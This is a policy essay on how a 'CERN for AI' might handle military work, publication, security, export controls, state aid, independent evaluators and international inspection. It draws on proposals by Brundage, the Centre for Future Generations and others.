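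On military uses, Brundage writes "I'm not sure". One of his ideas is to negotiate separate arms-control agreements for less capable military AI and use the project's technology to detect violations. Another is to allow defensive military work after all and share the results widely, so that no country gains an advantage in attack. Allowing this work would end the project's civilian status, though perhaps for a good reason.

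Other parts of the plan would bring in intelligence agencies anyway. The NSA might regularly test the project's defences, and Brundage acknowledges the risk that the national security state would capture the project or appear to. He also suggests that the project could give intelligence services some of its technology to help them find secret AI projects elsewhere, provided this didn't compromise its neutrality, though it is hard to see how it wouldn't. One warning sign he mentions is that a group of scientists has stopped publishing, which would also be true of the institution's own staff. Georgy Flyorov noticed this sign among American physicists in 1942.

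Two other proposals would go further and concentrate frontier AI in one place. The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which researchers proposed in 2023, would be a highly secure institution and the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes one facility for training frontier models and a separate international agency to monitor it. The facility would share its models under the agency's supervision, and countries could build up large amounts of computing power only if they signed a verifiable commitment to safe practices.

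If the institution had a monopoly, armies could not get a frontier model anywhere else, so they would press it harder for access. But if the ban on other projects held, no rival army would have a frontier model either, and each member would have less reason to want one. This depends entirely on whether somebody can detect cheating. The Future of Life Institute's design has an advantage here, because one organisation would build the models and another would check for cheating.

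### Two tiers under one roof

In *CERN for AI*, published by the Centre for Future Generations in 2024, Juijn and colleagues propose an institution that is open except where it must be secure. Most research would be in a lower tier at SL1–2, where outside researchers and companies could take part. This would include work on applications and on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model.

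The upper tier, at SL3–4, would hold models whose abilities passed certain risk thresholds. It would also house a unit that assesses threats from AI and warns governments, and "defensive technology programs" such as automated cybersecurity, flagging disinformation and intelligence gathering. Governments that wanted access would have to meet strict cybersecurity standards, and countries that joined later might also have to meet rule-of-law standards.

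These tiers sort work by how sensitive it is, not by who it is for. A model too good at biology to publish would be in the same upper tier as a tool for gathering intelligence, and an outsider could not tell which of them accounted for that tier's budget. A purpose rule could allow intelligence gathering for a police force but would forbid the same work for military intelligence, and the list of programmes doesn't specify the customer. The European Space Agency's history suggests that members would be tempted to let the word "defensive" cover both.

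SL3–4 also looks too low. Juijn and colleagues expected a multi-billion-euro institution to face attackers with up to $10 million, and thought it might need SL5 later, as its models became more valuable. Frontier models now find weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet, so the best state hackers would surely make a new frontier model a top-priority target. The institution would probably need SL5 as soon as it had such a model, and may be unable to reach that level without an intelligence agency's help.

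The think tank's second report, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), keeps the tiers but changes how people would work in them. It proposes spreading most lower-tier research across partner institutions in several countries. Upper-tier programmes would almost always use in-house teams with "very limited external collaboration". This makes sense for security, but it would keep out visitors like those at CERN, who have no reason to help the management hide anything.

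Petropoulos and colleagues also make secrecy an exception that needs a reason. Staff who hid information without a clear security reason could see their programme closed. For the institution's most advanced models, the report proposes three forms of release, depending on the danger:

1. The institution publishes the weights.
2. If publication would be too risky, qualified firms receive the weights under licence and help to fund the research.
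3. If even that would be too risky, the institution keeps the weights and runs the model as a service.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise argues that a model's degree of openness should depend on its demonstrated safety and the risks in context, not on ideology or precedent.

The institution would gain control over military use as it gave up openness, so the non-military rule would be easiest to enforce on the models the public knew least about. It would have no control over how published weights were used. If it licensed the weights to firms instead, it would have to trust those firms, and the most obvious European candidate, Mistral, already works for armed forces. It could turn military customers away only by running the model itself.

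### Open and civilian

In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, the mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos (2026) argues for public AI built around science. He wrote it after OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. He fears a two-tier system in which only researchers chosen by AI companies can use the strongest models. He wants governments to pay for frontier AI that academics could use for free. Researchers with larger projects would apply for more computing power. He thinks the European Union and Canada are well placed to build it together.

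The model would be "open" only in the sense that CERN's accelerators are. Scientists would get structured access to it, but not its weights. Armies would have no free copy, and reviewers could reject large projects with a military purpose.

Koukoulopoulos also wants strong confidentiality, because prompts and uploaded drafts can reveal a researcher's unpublished ideas. He points out that some research involves sensitive or even classified data. But an institution that promises not to look at its users' work can't notice when one of them is designing a weapon. It could instead require users to publish, within a set time, what they achieved with public computing power. That would preserve confidentiality while the work was under way, but it would probably exclude users with classified data.

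An institution can also stay open by choosing a less dangerous subject, as CERN's founders did when they left out the reactor. The AI Safety Project, a proposal from 2023, would have brought leading researchers and engineers together to work on AI safety. Such a body could publish most of its findings with less risk than a laboratory that builds frontier models. But armies also want models that follow instructions reliably, so safety research is more useful to them than measurements of a particle's mass. Researchers would also need access to the strongest models, whose owners would want their secrets protected.

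### Institutions that accept military work

An institution could drop the non-military rule and keep publishing, especially in basic research. Petropoulos and colleagues base much of their design on DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and on the civilian agencies that imitate it. They note that such agencies often practise open science, and that DARPA's early work included the computer network that grew into the internet.

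Military work and open publication are harder to combine as the work gets closer to practical use. An army that pays for a targeting system wants it before its enemies have it, and would prefer that they not know how it works. An institution that accepted such work and tried to publish everything would probably lose the customer or start making exceptions to its publication rule.

A closed institution that does military work is the easiest kind to understand, because it doesn't have to prove a civilian purpose. People who want one often call it a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the programme that built the first atomic bombs. Brundage associates that label with national goals and military uses, and "CERN for AI" with global and civilian ones, but he expects the two projects to take many of the same steps, especially on security.

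That similarity is a serious weakness of the closed and civilian design. Its members could start using the model for military work without changing their computing sites or adding guards, and outsiders might not find out for years. An open institution would first have to stop publishing, which everyone in the field would notice. Regular publication therefore helps outsiders detect a switch to military work, even if nobody reads the papers closely.

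| Combination | Closest examples | What armies get | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and civilian | Koukoulopoulos's public AI, the AI Safety Project | Published findings, plus the model if its weights are open | Papers, and users' results if users must publish |
| Closed and civilian | Brundage's plan, MAGIC | Nothing, unless members change the policy | What evaluators or inspectors may report |
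| Two tiers | The Centre for Future Generations' designs | Everything in the open tier, and perhaps defensive tools | The open tier |
| Open, any use | DARPA's published research | Published findings, plus whatever they commission | Basic research, but few finished military systems |
| Closed with military work | A "Manhattan Project for AI" | Members' armies get the model and others get nothing | Very little |

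### Could structured access prove a civilian purpose?

A closed institution needs some other evidence that it is civilian, and structured access would provide a little. Outside scientists could test what the model can do and, with the special interfaces Brundage suggests, study its internal workings without taking a copy of the weights. They could also check any claim by the institution that its model refuses to help with weapons.

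But outside users would be checking only the version they were given. The institution could have retrained another copy for an air force and kept it on a different server. Structured access lets the institution learn a lot about its outside users, but they learn very little about its other customers.

### Resident evaluators

Another option is to let a few outsiders see what the public can't. Anthropic began doing this in October 2026 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share their evidence and conclusions.

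Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and space in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require redactions.

An earlier review had stricter formal terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut any part of it, but it removed nothing.

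Anthropic removed more material when METR had seen more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the confidential information.

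Readers are much better off knowing that evidence is missing, because they can then discount the conclusion. METR also published a disagreement with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Still, outsiders mostly have to trust METR here, whereas they can check a physicist's published data themselves.

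Before the arrangement began, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR had too few staff and too many ties to Anthropic, which could revoke METR's authority at will. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. A financial auditor with similar ties might have to step aside.

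A treaty could fix part of this by guaranteeing the evaluators' access, paying them from a fund that the institution's management didn't control, and letting someone other than management decide on redactions. The social ties would be harder to avoid, because few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them and many of those people know one another.

The evaluators would also have to do a different job. METR assesses the risks of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic openly does military work. To judge whether an institution was civilian, evaluators would have to read its contracts and check who used its computers and for what. Much of this is ordinary auditing, and the evidence, such as a contract with a defence ministry, would often be less ambiguous than the evidence about AI research, which METR says had several plausible interpretations. The difficult cases would be projects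 with a civilian customer and an obvious military use, such as the tool for finding software flaws.

### Inspection by rivals

Friendly evaluators may not look hard enough, and a rival government would not believe them. The rival's own inspectors would look very hard, and if Chinese inspectors reported that a Western institution did no military work, almost everyone would believe them. But they would also be well placed to steal from the institution. No security level is designed to stop attackers whom the institution has invited in, and an inspector can remember a training method after one look at a screen.

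*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that governments should put inspection ahead of any joint laboratory. It recommends a treaty that sets red lines for AI, followed by a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. It assumes that the main obstacle to safety is a lack of enforcement, which more research would do little to fix. It also suggests that merging the leading companies would be far harder than creating a new agency. This is a good reason not to rely on a CERN for AI to make the world's AI safe. But if somebody does build a closed institution, it will still need inspectors, so inspection and a joint laboratory are less opposed than the title implies.

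Diverted uranium is easier to detect than a copied model, because inspectors can weigh the uranium that is left, whereas copying a model leaves the original unchanged. Inspectors of an AI institution could confirm what happened on its computers but not what an army was doing with a copy elsewhere. Very strong security would help. Brundage wants a data centre from which nobody can remove a model's weights without a highly visible series of decisions involving many people. If that worked, inspectors could watch one site and be fairly confident that they had seen everything.

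Inspectors might not need to see the weights or the training methods. The institution could log every job its computers run and let inspectors read a random sample. If one job in a hundred were military, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Large-scale military work would therefore be hard to hide. If only one job in 100,000 were military, inspectors would have to read about 300,000 for the same chance of finding one, so they could easily miss a small secret project.

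The calculation depends on the log being complete and on inspectors recognising military jobs. A job that trains a model to spot vehicles in aerial photographs could be for a traffic authority or an artillery unit. The log would also reveal civilian users' unpublished ideas, which Koukoulopoulos wants to protect. One possible remedy is an AI system that reads every job and reports only the suspicious ones. Petropoulos and colleagues speculate that AI tools might improve transparency without weakening security. The rivals would also have to agree on a system that neither side had secretly trained to overlook something.

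The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country hide sensitive equipment from inspectors if it finds another way to show that it is complying. An AI institution could likewise keep its training methods secret and show its compliance another way. But the technical methods for such checks are not ready. Brundage says a key challenge is to let sceptical outsiders verify an AI system without weakening its security, and was considering founding an organisation to work on this and related problems.

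### Who decides what to withhold?

Whoever can declare a result too dangerous to publish has a lot of power, because outsiders can't examine the evidence for the decision. The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint divides this power among several bodies. The institution's leadership assigns each programme to a tier after a three-month trial. A board of independent experts advises on releasing models, and a board of political representatives from the member countries approves the most important releases. Another independent board audits the institution and publishes parts of its findings, which management may not influence.

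Petropoulos and colleagues deliberately chose political representatives. They argue that AI is already political and that appearing neutral would only invite hidden influence. That view is reasonable, but it means the people who approve a release would answer to governments with armies. Government delegates also make up CERN's Council, but the publication rule leaves them no dangerous results to withhold.

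Votes on the political board could depend partly on how much each country had paid, and major decisions could require a large majority. If a release needed that majority, a few large contributors could block it. They might sincerely fear misuse, or they might want to reserve the model for their own companies or armed forces. Brundage worries about a similar tactic, in which a country votes to slow the joint project while its own secret one catches up.

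The institution would have its own reasons to exaggerate danger. According to the blueprint, running the most dangerous models as a service could bring in more money than the research programmes cost. Publishing the weights would bring in much less, so the institution would earn more from a model it had judged too dangerous to release. Managers could also cite security to hide a failed project or an embarrassing test. The audits would help with this, provided the auditors could see the upper tier.

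A treaty could make abuse harder by setting different defaults for different kinds of results. Delegates should need the large majority to withhold a paper or a test result, because publication is CERN's normal practice. Weights should be withheld by default for a limited time, since members can publish them later but can't recall them once they're out. Each decision to withhold could expire on a set date and be listed in a public register with at least a general reason. The terms that let METR disclose redactions show that a company can accept something similar.

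The most useful safeguard would probably be a rule that no member's army may have a result that the public can't. This would remove the main military reason for keeping results secret and give evaluators something definite to check. The rule would need an exception for software fixes, because armies run the same faulty software as everyone else. The institution could usually give them a fix without explaining how to exploit the flaw, but a defence ministry with good engineers can often work that out from the fix.

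Founders would also have to decide who may sit on these boards as models become more capable. Petropoulos and colleagues propose agreeing in advance on new checks to add when AI passes certain thresholds. They expect that extreme dual-use capabilities could require wide security clearances, more vetting and more centralisation. National security services normally issue these clearances, so a government could refuse one to an expert who kept voting to publish, removing them from the board without having to explain why.

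## What would a CERN for AI lose by dropping each rule?

A CERN for AI could avoid most security clearances by refusing military work and publishing its results. Requiring clearances would give governments some say over whom it employs. Dropping the rule against military work would mainly affect who was willing to join, while dropping the rule for open publication would mainly affect what staff could legally tell one another and what outsiders could check.

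### Members and staff

A government has little reason to send money and scientists to a laboratory that may be arming its rival. If an AI institution did work for its members' defence ministries, states that felt threatened by those members would probably leave or never join. CERN's experience is the best evidence that refusing such work helps. John Ellis points out in the collection by Altmann and colleagues that CERN has hosted research teams even from Israel and Palestine.

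An institution that wants rivals as members probably needs a rule against military work, but the rule can't keep them working together once their governments want to stop. CERN's Council ended its cooperation with Russia and Belarus while its own rule was fully in force.

Lost partners may also be slow to return. Altmann and colleagues report that many of the expelled scientists would refuse to come back even if CERN lifted its sanctions. Ali and colleagues asked whether countries in Africa, South America and the Middle and Far East would still trust CERN. Both groups opposed the Council's decision and gave no figures, but their concern is reasonable. An institution that dropped its rule during a war might not regain its members by restoring the rule afterwards.

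An institution that never planned to admit rivals would lose less by allowing military work. The Centre for Future Generations' design might hold later members to rule-of-law standards, which would keep out many rivals. But military work could also put off friendly neutral countries. Switzerland was on good terms with all of CERN's founders in 1951 and still refused to host a laboratory that did military work.

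Some scientists would leave too. Alexander Glazov worried that people who chose civilian research at DESY would have to act against their beliefs or quit. That worry may be even more relevant to AI, because a good AI researcher can usually find another job quickly, often a better-paid one, while a particle physicist who leaves a large laboratory may have nowhere else to do the same work. A public institution that couldn't match company salaries would depend on its mission to attract people, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't offer a purely civilian mission.

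But those companies have plenty of excellent staff. There is little sign that Google struggled to hire after it dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. Some researchers would be keener to join an institution that helped defend Europe.

FONAS, the association of German-speaking disarmament researchers, warned in February 2025 that secrecy rules in dual-use projects could exclude foreign researchers, regardless of their views on military work.

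### Fences, theft and missiles

Military work would also change the site. Ellis thinks CERN could perhaps keep working with DESY if a fence separated DESY's military groups from the rest, but he fears that a divided campus would permanently change the laboratory's character. In an AI institution, the separation would mostly be between computer systems. The institution might have to keep a second copy of its best model on a network that only cleared staff could access. The military copy would tend to get more of the improvements, because the military team could use any civilian advance, while its own advances would often be secret.

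Glazov adds that military research attracts hackers. DESY's computing centres now require two-factor authentication, which makes remote break-ins harder but gives attackers a reason to target employees in person for their devices. Military research would create a serious new risk for a physics laboratory. It would add less risk at a frontier AI institution, because states would try to steal its model weights whether or not it worked for an army.

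Glazov also claims that a laboratory doing military research could become a legitimate target in a war. The law of armed conflict partly supports him. Under Article 52 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which most states have joined, an army may attack an object only if the object's nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A laboratory whose research might improve drones in five years is probably not a lawful target, but a data centre that runs a targeting model for an army during a war almost certainly is, even if hospitals use the same computers.

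The attacker would still have to take precautions, and to call off the attack if the expected harm to civilians was excessive compared with the military gain. These duties matter for a laboratory in the middle of Hamburg. Civilian researchers don't become lawful targets just by working on weapons, but an attack on the building could still kill or injure them.

A treaty's ban on military work does not make a site immune from attack, because the test depends on what happens there. Suppose a civilian institution runs its model as a service for a member's government, and the army starts to use the service in combat. The servers could become a target even though nobody at the institution had agreed to military work. Publishing the weights makes the institution safer in this respect, because an army that downloaded them would run the model on its own computers, and those would be at risk instead.

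### Defence money

In return for these losses, the institution could gain a lot of military funding. Altmann and colleagues note that several EU countries have already raised military spending to 2 per cent of GDP and are being asked for 3.5 or even 5 per cent. The EU's economy produces roughly €18 trillion a year, so raising military spending from 2 to 3.5 per cent of GDP across the Union would add about €270 billion a year. One per cent of that increase would exceed CERN's annual budget.

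Political support would probably come with the money. Germany's 2025 coalition agreement promised to remove obstacles to dual-use research and named AI among the technologies to promote for the armed forces. A defence minister would support a laboratory that contributed to this work when budgets were tight.

Military money doesn't always turn an institution towards weapons. Austria's defence ministry supports basic research of some relevance to it through a commission at the Austrian Academy of Sciences. Swedish universities have nothing like a civil clause and have begun to cooperate more closely with the defence sector, yet the vast majority of their research is civilian. These examples are good evidence that one army contract doesn't ruin a university, but they are less reassuring for an AI institution with a single main product. A university can keep a drone project separate from its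 other research, while an AI institution's military and civilian customers would all depend on the same model.

### One researcher under two export laws

The legal burden of secrecy comes mainly from export controls, which require a government licence before anyone sends certain sensitive goods or knowledge abroad. Suppose an AI institution has sites in California and Germany and employs a Chinese engineer who has only temporary visas. Her team is studying how to make a new AI chip whose performance is above the thresholds on both the American and European control lists. Most AI research, including ordinary training methods, would be on neither list.

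The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the American rules, the Export Administration Regulations. They don't apply to the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend and are free to publish. According to BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, this exemption ends once somebody decides to keep the results restricted or proprietary.

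That decision matters to the engineer because an export doesn't have to cross a border. Under BIS's *Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. According to BIS's *Release*, people can release technology by talking about it or by letting someone inspect an item that reveals it. As long as the team is free to publish, a colleague can explain its results to her without a licence. If management decides to keep them secret, the same explanation becomes an export to China and needs one. BIS's *Deemed Exports* says American permanent residents are exempt, so the explanation wouldn't need a licence if she had a green card.

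The exemption covers only what the research produces, so she would need a licence to see a manufacturer's controlled chip drawings even if her own team published everything.

Excluding foreigners to avoid needing licences might not help, either. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California considers the exemption lost if a project accepts citizenship-based restrictions on who may join the team. Such a restriction could therefore bring everyone on the project under the regulations.

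A safety review could have the same effect. The regulations allow a temporary delay to protect a patent, and they allow a sponsor to check that a paper doesn't reveal its confidential information. They make no similar allowance for an institution's own board to veto dangerous papers. If the board could veto any paper, one could argue that nobody on the staff was free to publish and that the whole institution had lost the exemption. Researchers who voluntarily submit their work to the US government for review can keep the exemption, provided they abide by the outcome. This gives an international institution an awkward incentive to submit its drafts to the US government before publishing them.

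Founders could reduce the problem by listing in advance the few subjects the board may review. They could also give each restriction an end date, because the exemption returns when the restriction ends.

European law restricts the engineer less. Under Regulation 2021/821, explaining the chip to her in Germany is not an export, but taking the details home to China or emailing them there is. *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), non-binding guidance for research organisations, adds that staff generally need a licence to open controlled files on the institution's server while abroad. Some member states are more lenient.

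European law is stricter about publication. It exempts technology that is already in the public domain, and in the Commission's view an intention to publish isn't enough. Publishing controlled technology can require a licence, as Ron Fouchier found with his influenza paper, and researchers may have to leave out the sensitive parts. Technology offered through structured access isn't in the public domain if somebody approves users one by one, though a fee or a registration open to everyone is acceptable.

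A second European exemption covers basic scientific research and depends on how close the work is to practical use. The Commission suggests using a nine-step scale of technological readiness. Results from the first two steps generally qualify, those from the third and fourth may, and later ones don't. Pure theory would therefore qualify and a method for manufacturing chips would not, whether or not the team planned to publish.

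| What happens with the chip research | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague explains it on site, and the team is free to publish | No licence | No licence |
| A colleague explains it on site after management has made it secret | Licence | No licence |
| The engineer takes unpublished details to China | Licence if the results are secret | Licence in either case |
| The team publishes it worldwide | No licence if nobody has restricted it | Probably a licence first |

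Under American law, secrecy can make it illegal for colleagues to talk freely, while under European law the publication rule may conflict with export controls. If an institution copied CERN's rule word for word, its host state could forbid it to publish some of its results. Its founders would need to settle that conflict in the treaty.

The example exaggerates the burden on most AI work. A result that loses the American exemption becomes subject to the regulations, but whether sharing it needs a licence depends on the control list and the destination. In January 2025 the US government announced controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted open weights, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The government soon said it would not enforce these controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*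 (2026) explains that BIS formally removed the control category for weights on 19 November 2026. For now, an institution could probably keep most of its models secret without licences for its foreign staff.

### Eighteen days in June

The US government can change this very quickly. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers.

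Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the models had not been under export restrictions before. Anthropic said the government was worried about ways to bypass the models' safeguards. The company considered these bypasses minor and common to other models. Lutnick relied partly on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*. He withdrew the requirement on 30 June, after 18 days (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)).

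The order probably wouldn't have covered published weights. Under eCFR's *Published*, the regulations don't apply to unclassified software that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Even if the order had covered them, nobody could have switched off the copies people had already downloaded. A research group in Lisbon with its own copy of a model would have kept working, while a group that relied on the American service had to stop.

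This gives any member that doesn't host the computers a strong reason to want the publication rule. The counterargument is that a government may one day have a good reason to shut off a model fast, and open weights make that impossible. A treaty could also protect members without publication, by requiring copies of the model in several countries and forbidding any host to cut off other members. A host that believed its security was at stake might ignore the treaty, but the copies in other countries would still be running.

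### State aid

The EU also limits how governments may subsidise economic activity, and sharing research results widely makes public funding easier under these limits. Under the Commission's framework for research aid, independent research and the open, non-exclusive sharing of its results normally count as non-economic, so public money for them is usually not state aid. The General Block Exemption Regulation lets governments pay up to 15 percentage points more of the cost of a company's applied research project if the company shares the results widely, for instance in open publications or free software.

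An institution that stopped publishing would not automatically lose its public funding, because it could still qualify as a research organisation. The definition in the European Commission's export guidance includes bodies whose main goal is to do independent research *or* to spread the results widely, and the state-aid rules use much the same wording.

The risk would be greater if the institution sold access to its models or licensed them to favoured companies. These are economic activities, so the institution would need separate accounts for them, and competing developers could complain that taxpayers were subsidising a rival. The Centre for Future Generations' idea of funding research by running the most dangerous models as a service would raise the same problem.

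### Errors, poorer members and taxpayers

Publication lets outsiders find mistakes, and an institution that gave it up would have to find more of them itself. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that openness has mostly helped defenders in ordinary software, but they expected it to help less with very capable models. Looking for safety problems in a model takes a lot of time and resources, it is often unclear how to fix them, and the developer can't make users install a fix. They recommended giving researchers and auditors structured access instead.

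Structured access is a good substitute for open publication when outsiders want to test how a model behaves, but a poor one when they want to check claims about how the institution trained it or an unpublished mathematical result. A secretive institution with a hundred results as hard to check as Anthropic's attack on weakened AES would soon have too few people to check them.

Dropping open publication could hurt poorer members more than richer ones. CERN's members pay according to their national income, but they can all read the same papers. Once an institution withholds its results, somebody has to decide who gets them, and the largest contributors will expect to come first. But a country without a large data centre can do little with a frontier model's weights, so free use of a hosted model might serve Portugal or Bulgaria better than a download would. The treaty would have to guarantee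 them a share of that use, because a share that depended on goodwill would shrink whenever computing power was scarce.

Secrecy would also make the cost harder to justify to taxpayers. Defence ministries spend billions on secret work, and voters mostly accept it because they can see why a submarine's design should be secret. An institution that called itself civilian would have to explain why its results needed to be secret too.

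### What secrecy makes possible

Secrecy also has benefits. Rivals would have to steal a result or discover it independently instead of just reading it. According to the Commission's guidance, exporters can bring equipment back but can almost never recover technology. The size of the benefit depends on how good the institution's security is. Good security is expensive, and an institution that published everything would have far less to guard.

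The stronger reason to drop the publication rule is that some safety research can't be done responsibly under it. A team might want to know how far a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. If the team had to publish all its results, its report could serve as a manual for making one, so it would have to leave the question to companies and intelligence agencies. Seger and colleagues want developers, before releasing a model, to consider how somebody could retrain it for misuse. Testing this properly means retraining the model that way, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and the testers must then lock up or delete the dangerous version.

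An exception for hazardous results would provide most of this benefit and let the institution keep publishing its other results. Seger and colleagues expect some models to become safe to release later as society's defences improve, so the exception needn't be permanent.

### Science, competitiveness or safety

How much these losses matter depends on the institution's purpose. Secrecy would hurt a body for open science most, because scientists would have little reason to prefer it to a company's laboratory. It could more easily survive some military funding, as the Swedish universities have, provided the army didn't ask it to withhold results.

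For an institution meant to make European industry more competitive, both rules are mostly disadvantages. The rule against military work would turn away armies, which are good customers, and open publication would let American and Chinese companies read its results for free. But publication would also let smaller European firms build on open models without asking permission. If the institution gave its best results only to a few large partners, the smaller firms would fund it through their taxes and gain little.

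A safety institution would suffer least from some secrecy, since its most important tests need it. But military work would damage it badly. A warning that a new training method was dangerous would be useful only if governments on all sides believed it, and the Chinese government would have good reason to suspect a trick if the warning came from a laboratory that worked for NATO armies.

### An inspectorate instead of a laboratory

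In 2026, some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI argued for red lines and IAEA-style inspectors instead of a joint laboratory, because they think safety needs enforcement more than research. The red lines would include capabilities that no developer may build. A new public laboratory would probably trail the leading companies by years, so it would have little influence over them. It would also compete with a treaty on red lines and inspections for politicians' attention.

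They can also point to the Seoul commitments of 2024 as a start. In these, leading companies promised to define thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. The ozone treaties are an encouraging precedent, because states signed a general convention in 1985, agreed on actual limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later, and then tightened them.

An inspectorate would have to be stricter than CERN about military work, since no state would admit inspectors who might be helping a rival's army. But it couldn't promise to publish everything, because companies and governments would show it their secrets only if it kept them. The IAEA, for example, treats much of what its inspectors learn as confidential.

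But in the nuclear case, the institution came before the red line. The IAEA began work in 1957, eleven years before states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became the basis for most of its inspections. The agency also has its own laboratories in Austria, where scientists analyse the samples that inspectors collect.

AI inspectors would need such a laboratory even more. Physicists knew how to measure uranium long before 1957, but nobody yet has a reliable way to rule out the training of a forbidden model at a data centre without also learning the owner's secrets. A public laboratory could develop one. It could also train inspectors, since many of the people with the right skills work for the companies that the inspectors would visit.

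This is a good case for a modest laboratory attached to an inspectorate, but not for spending billions on a frontier model. Such a laboratory could keep secret what inspectors learn about particular companies and publish its verification methods, because states will trust a method only if their own experts can examine it. Its supporters would still have to hurry. CERN's Convention took effect more than four years after Isidor Rabi's resolution, although only a dozen governments had to agree and none had to give up a weapon.
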